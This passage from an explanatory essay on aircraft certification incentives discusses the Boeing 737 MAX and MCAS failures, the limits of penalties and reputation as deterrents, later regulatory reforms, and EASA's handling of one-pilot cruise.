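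Certification can also lead a firm to keep machine learning out of certified equipment and offer it as an app on a pilot's tablet, which needs much lighter approval. Pilots may rely on the app despite the lighter approval. A company may also wait for a rival to pay for a new assurance method, since regulators and standards bodies will probably let everyone use it. Public research money is useful for developing these methods because no single firm captures the whole benefit.

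### Do the penalties work?

The MAX crashes cost Boeing far more than simulator training would have. They killed 346 people and, as Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, led to billions of dollars in losses. In January 2021 Boeing also agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge over misleading the FAA.

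But a penalty after a crash deters a company only if its managers recognise the risk beforehand. If they thought that avoiding simulator training added a 1% chance of a $10 billion loss, the expected cost would be $100 million, half the $200 million Boeing stood to lose on Southwest's firm orders alone. At 3% it would be $300 million, and the training would be worth paying for. Boeing's managers had little chance of estimating this risk properly when the chief project engineer didn't know how MCAS worked.

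Reputation also restrains manufacturers less than it appears to. Airbus and Boeing make most of the world's large airliners, so an airline that dislikes one company may wait years for an aircraft from the other. Airlines also wanted to avoid simulator training, so they shared Boeing's reason for keeping quiet about MCAS. Passengers, who carried much of the risk, had no part in the contract.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the company engineers who act on its behalf. These changes address failures that the House committee found, but they did not prevent a panel from blowing out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, after workers at Boeing's factory had failed to refit four bolts. The fault was in manufacturing rather than software, but Boeing had already suffered serious consequences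 for neglecting safety.

Certification has worked better so far with one-pilot cruise. EASA set equal safety as the standard, commissioned outside researchers and refused to assume that systems it had not seen would work. Its task was also easier than the FAA's with the MAX, because no finished aircraft was waiting for approval and no sales contract included a penalty if the regulator refused. By 2030, when EASA is due to decide, a manufacturer could have both a finished aircraft and such a contract.
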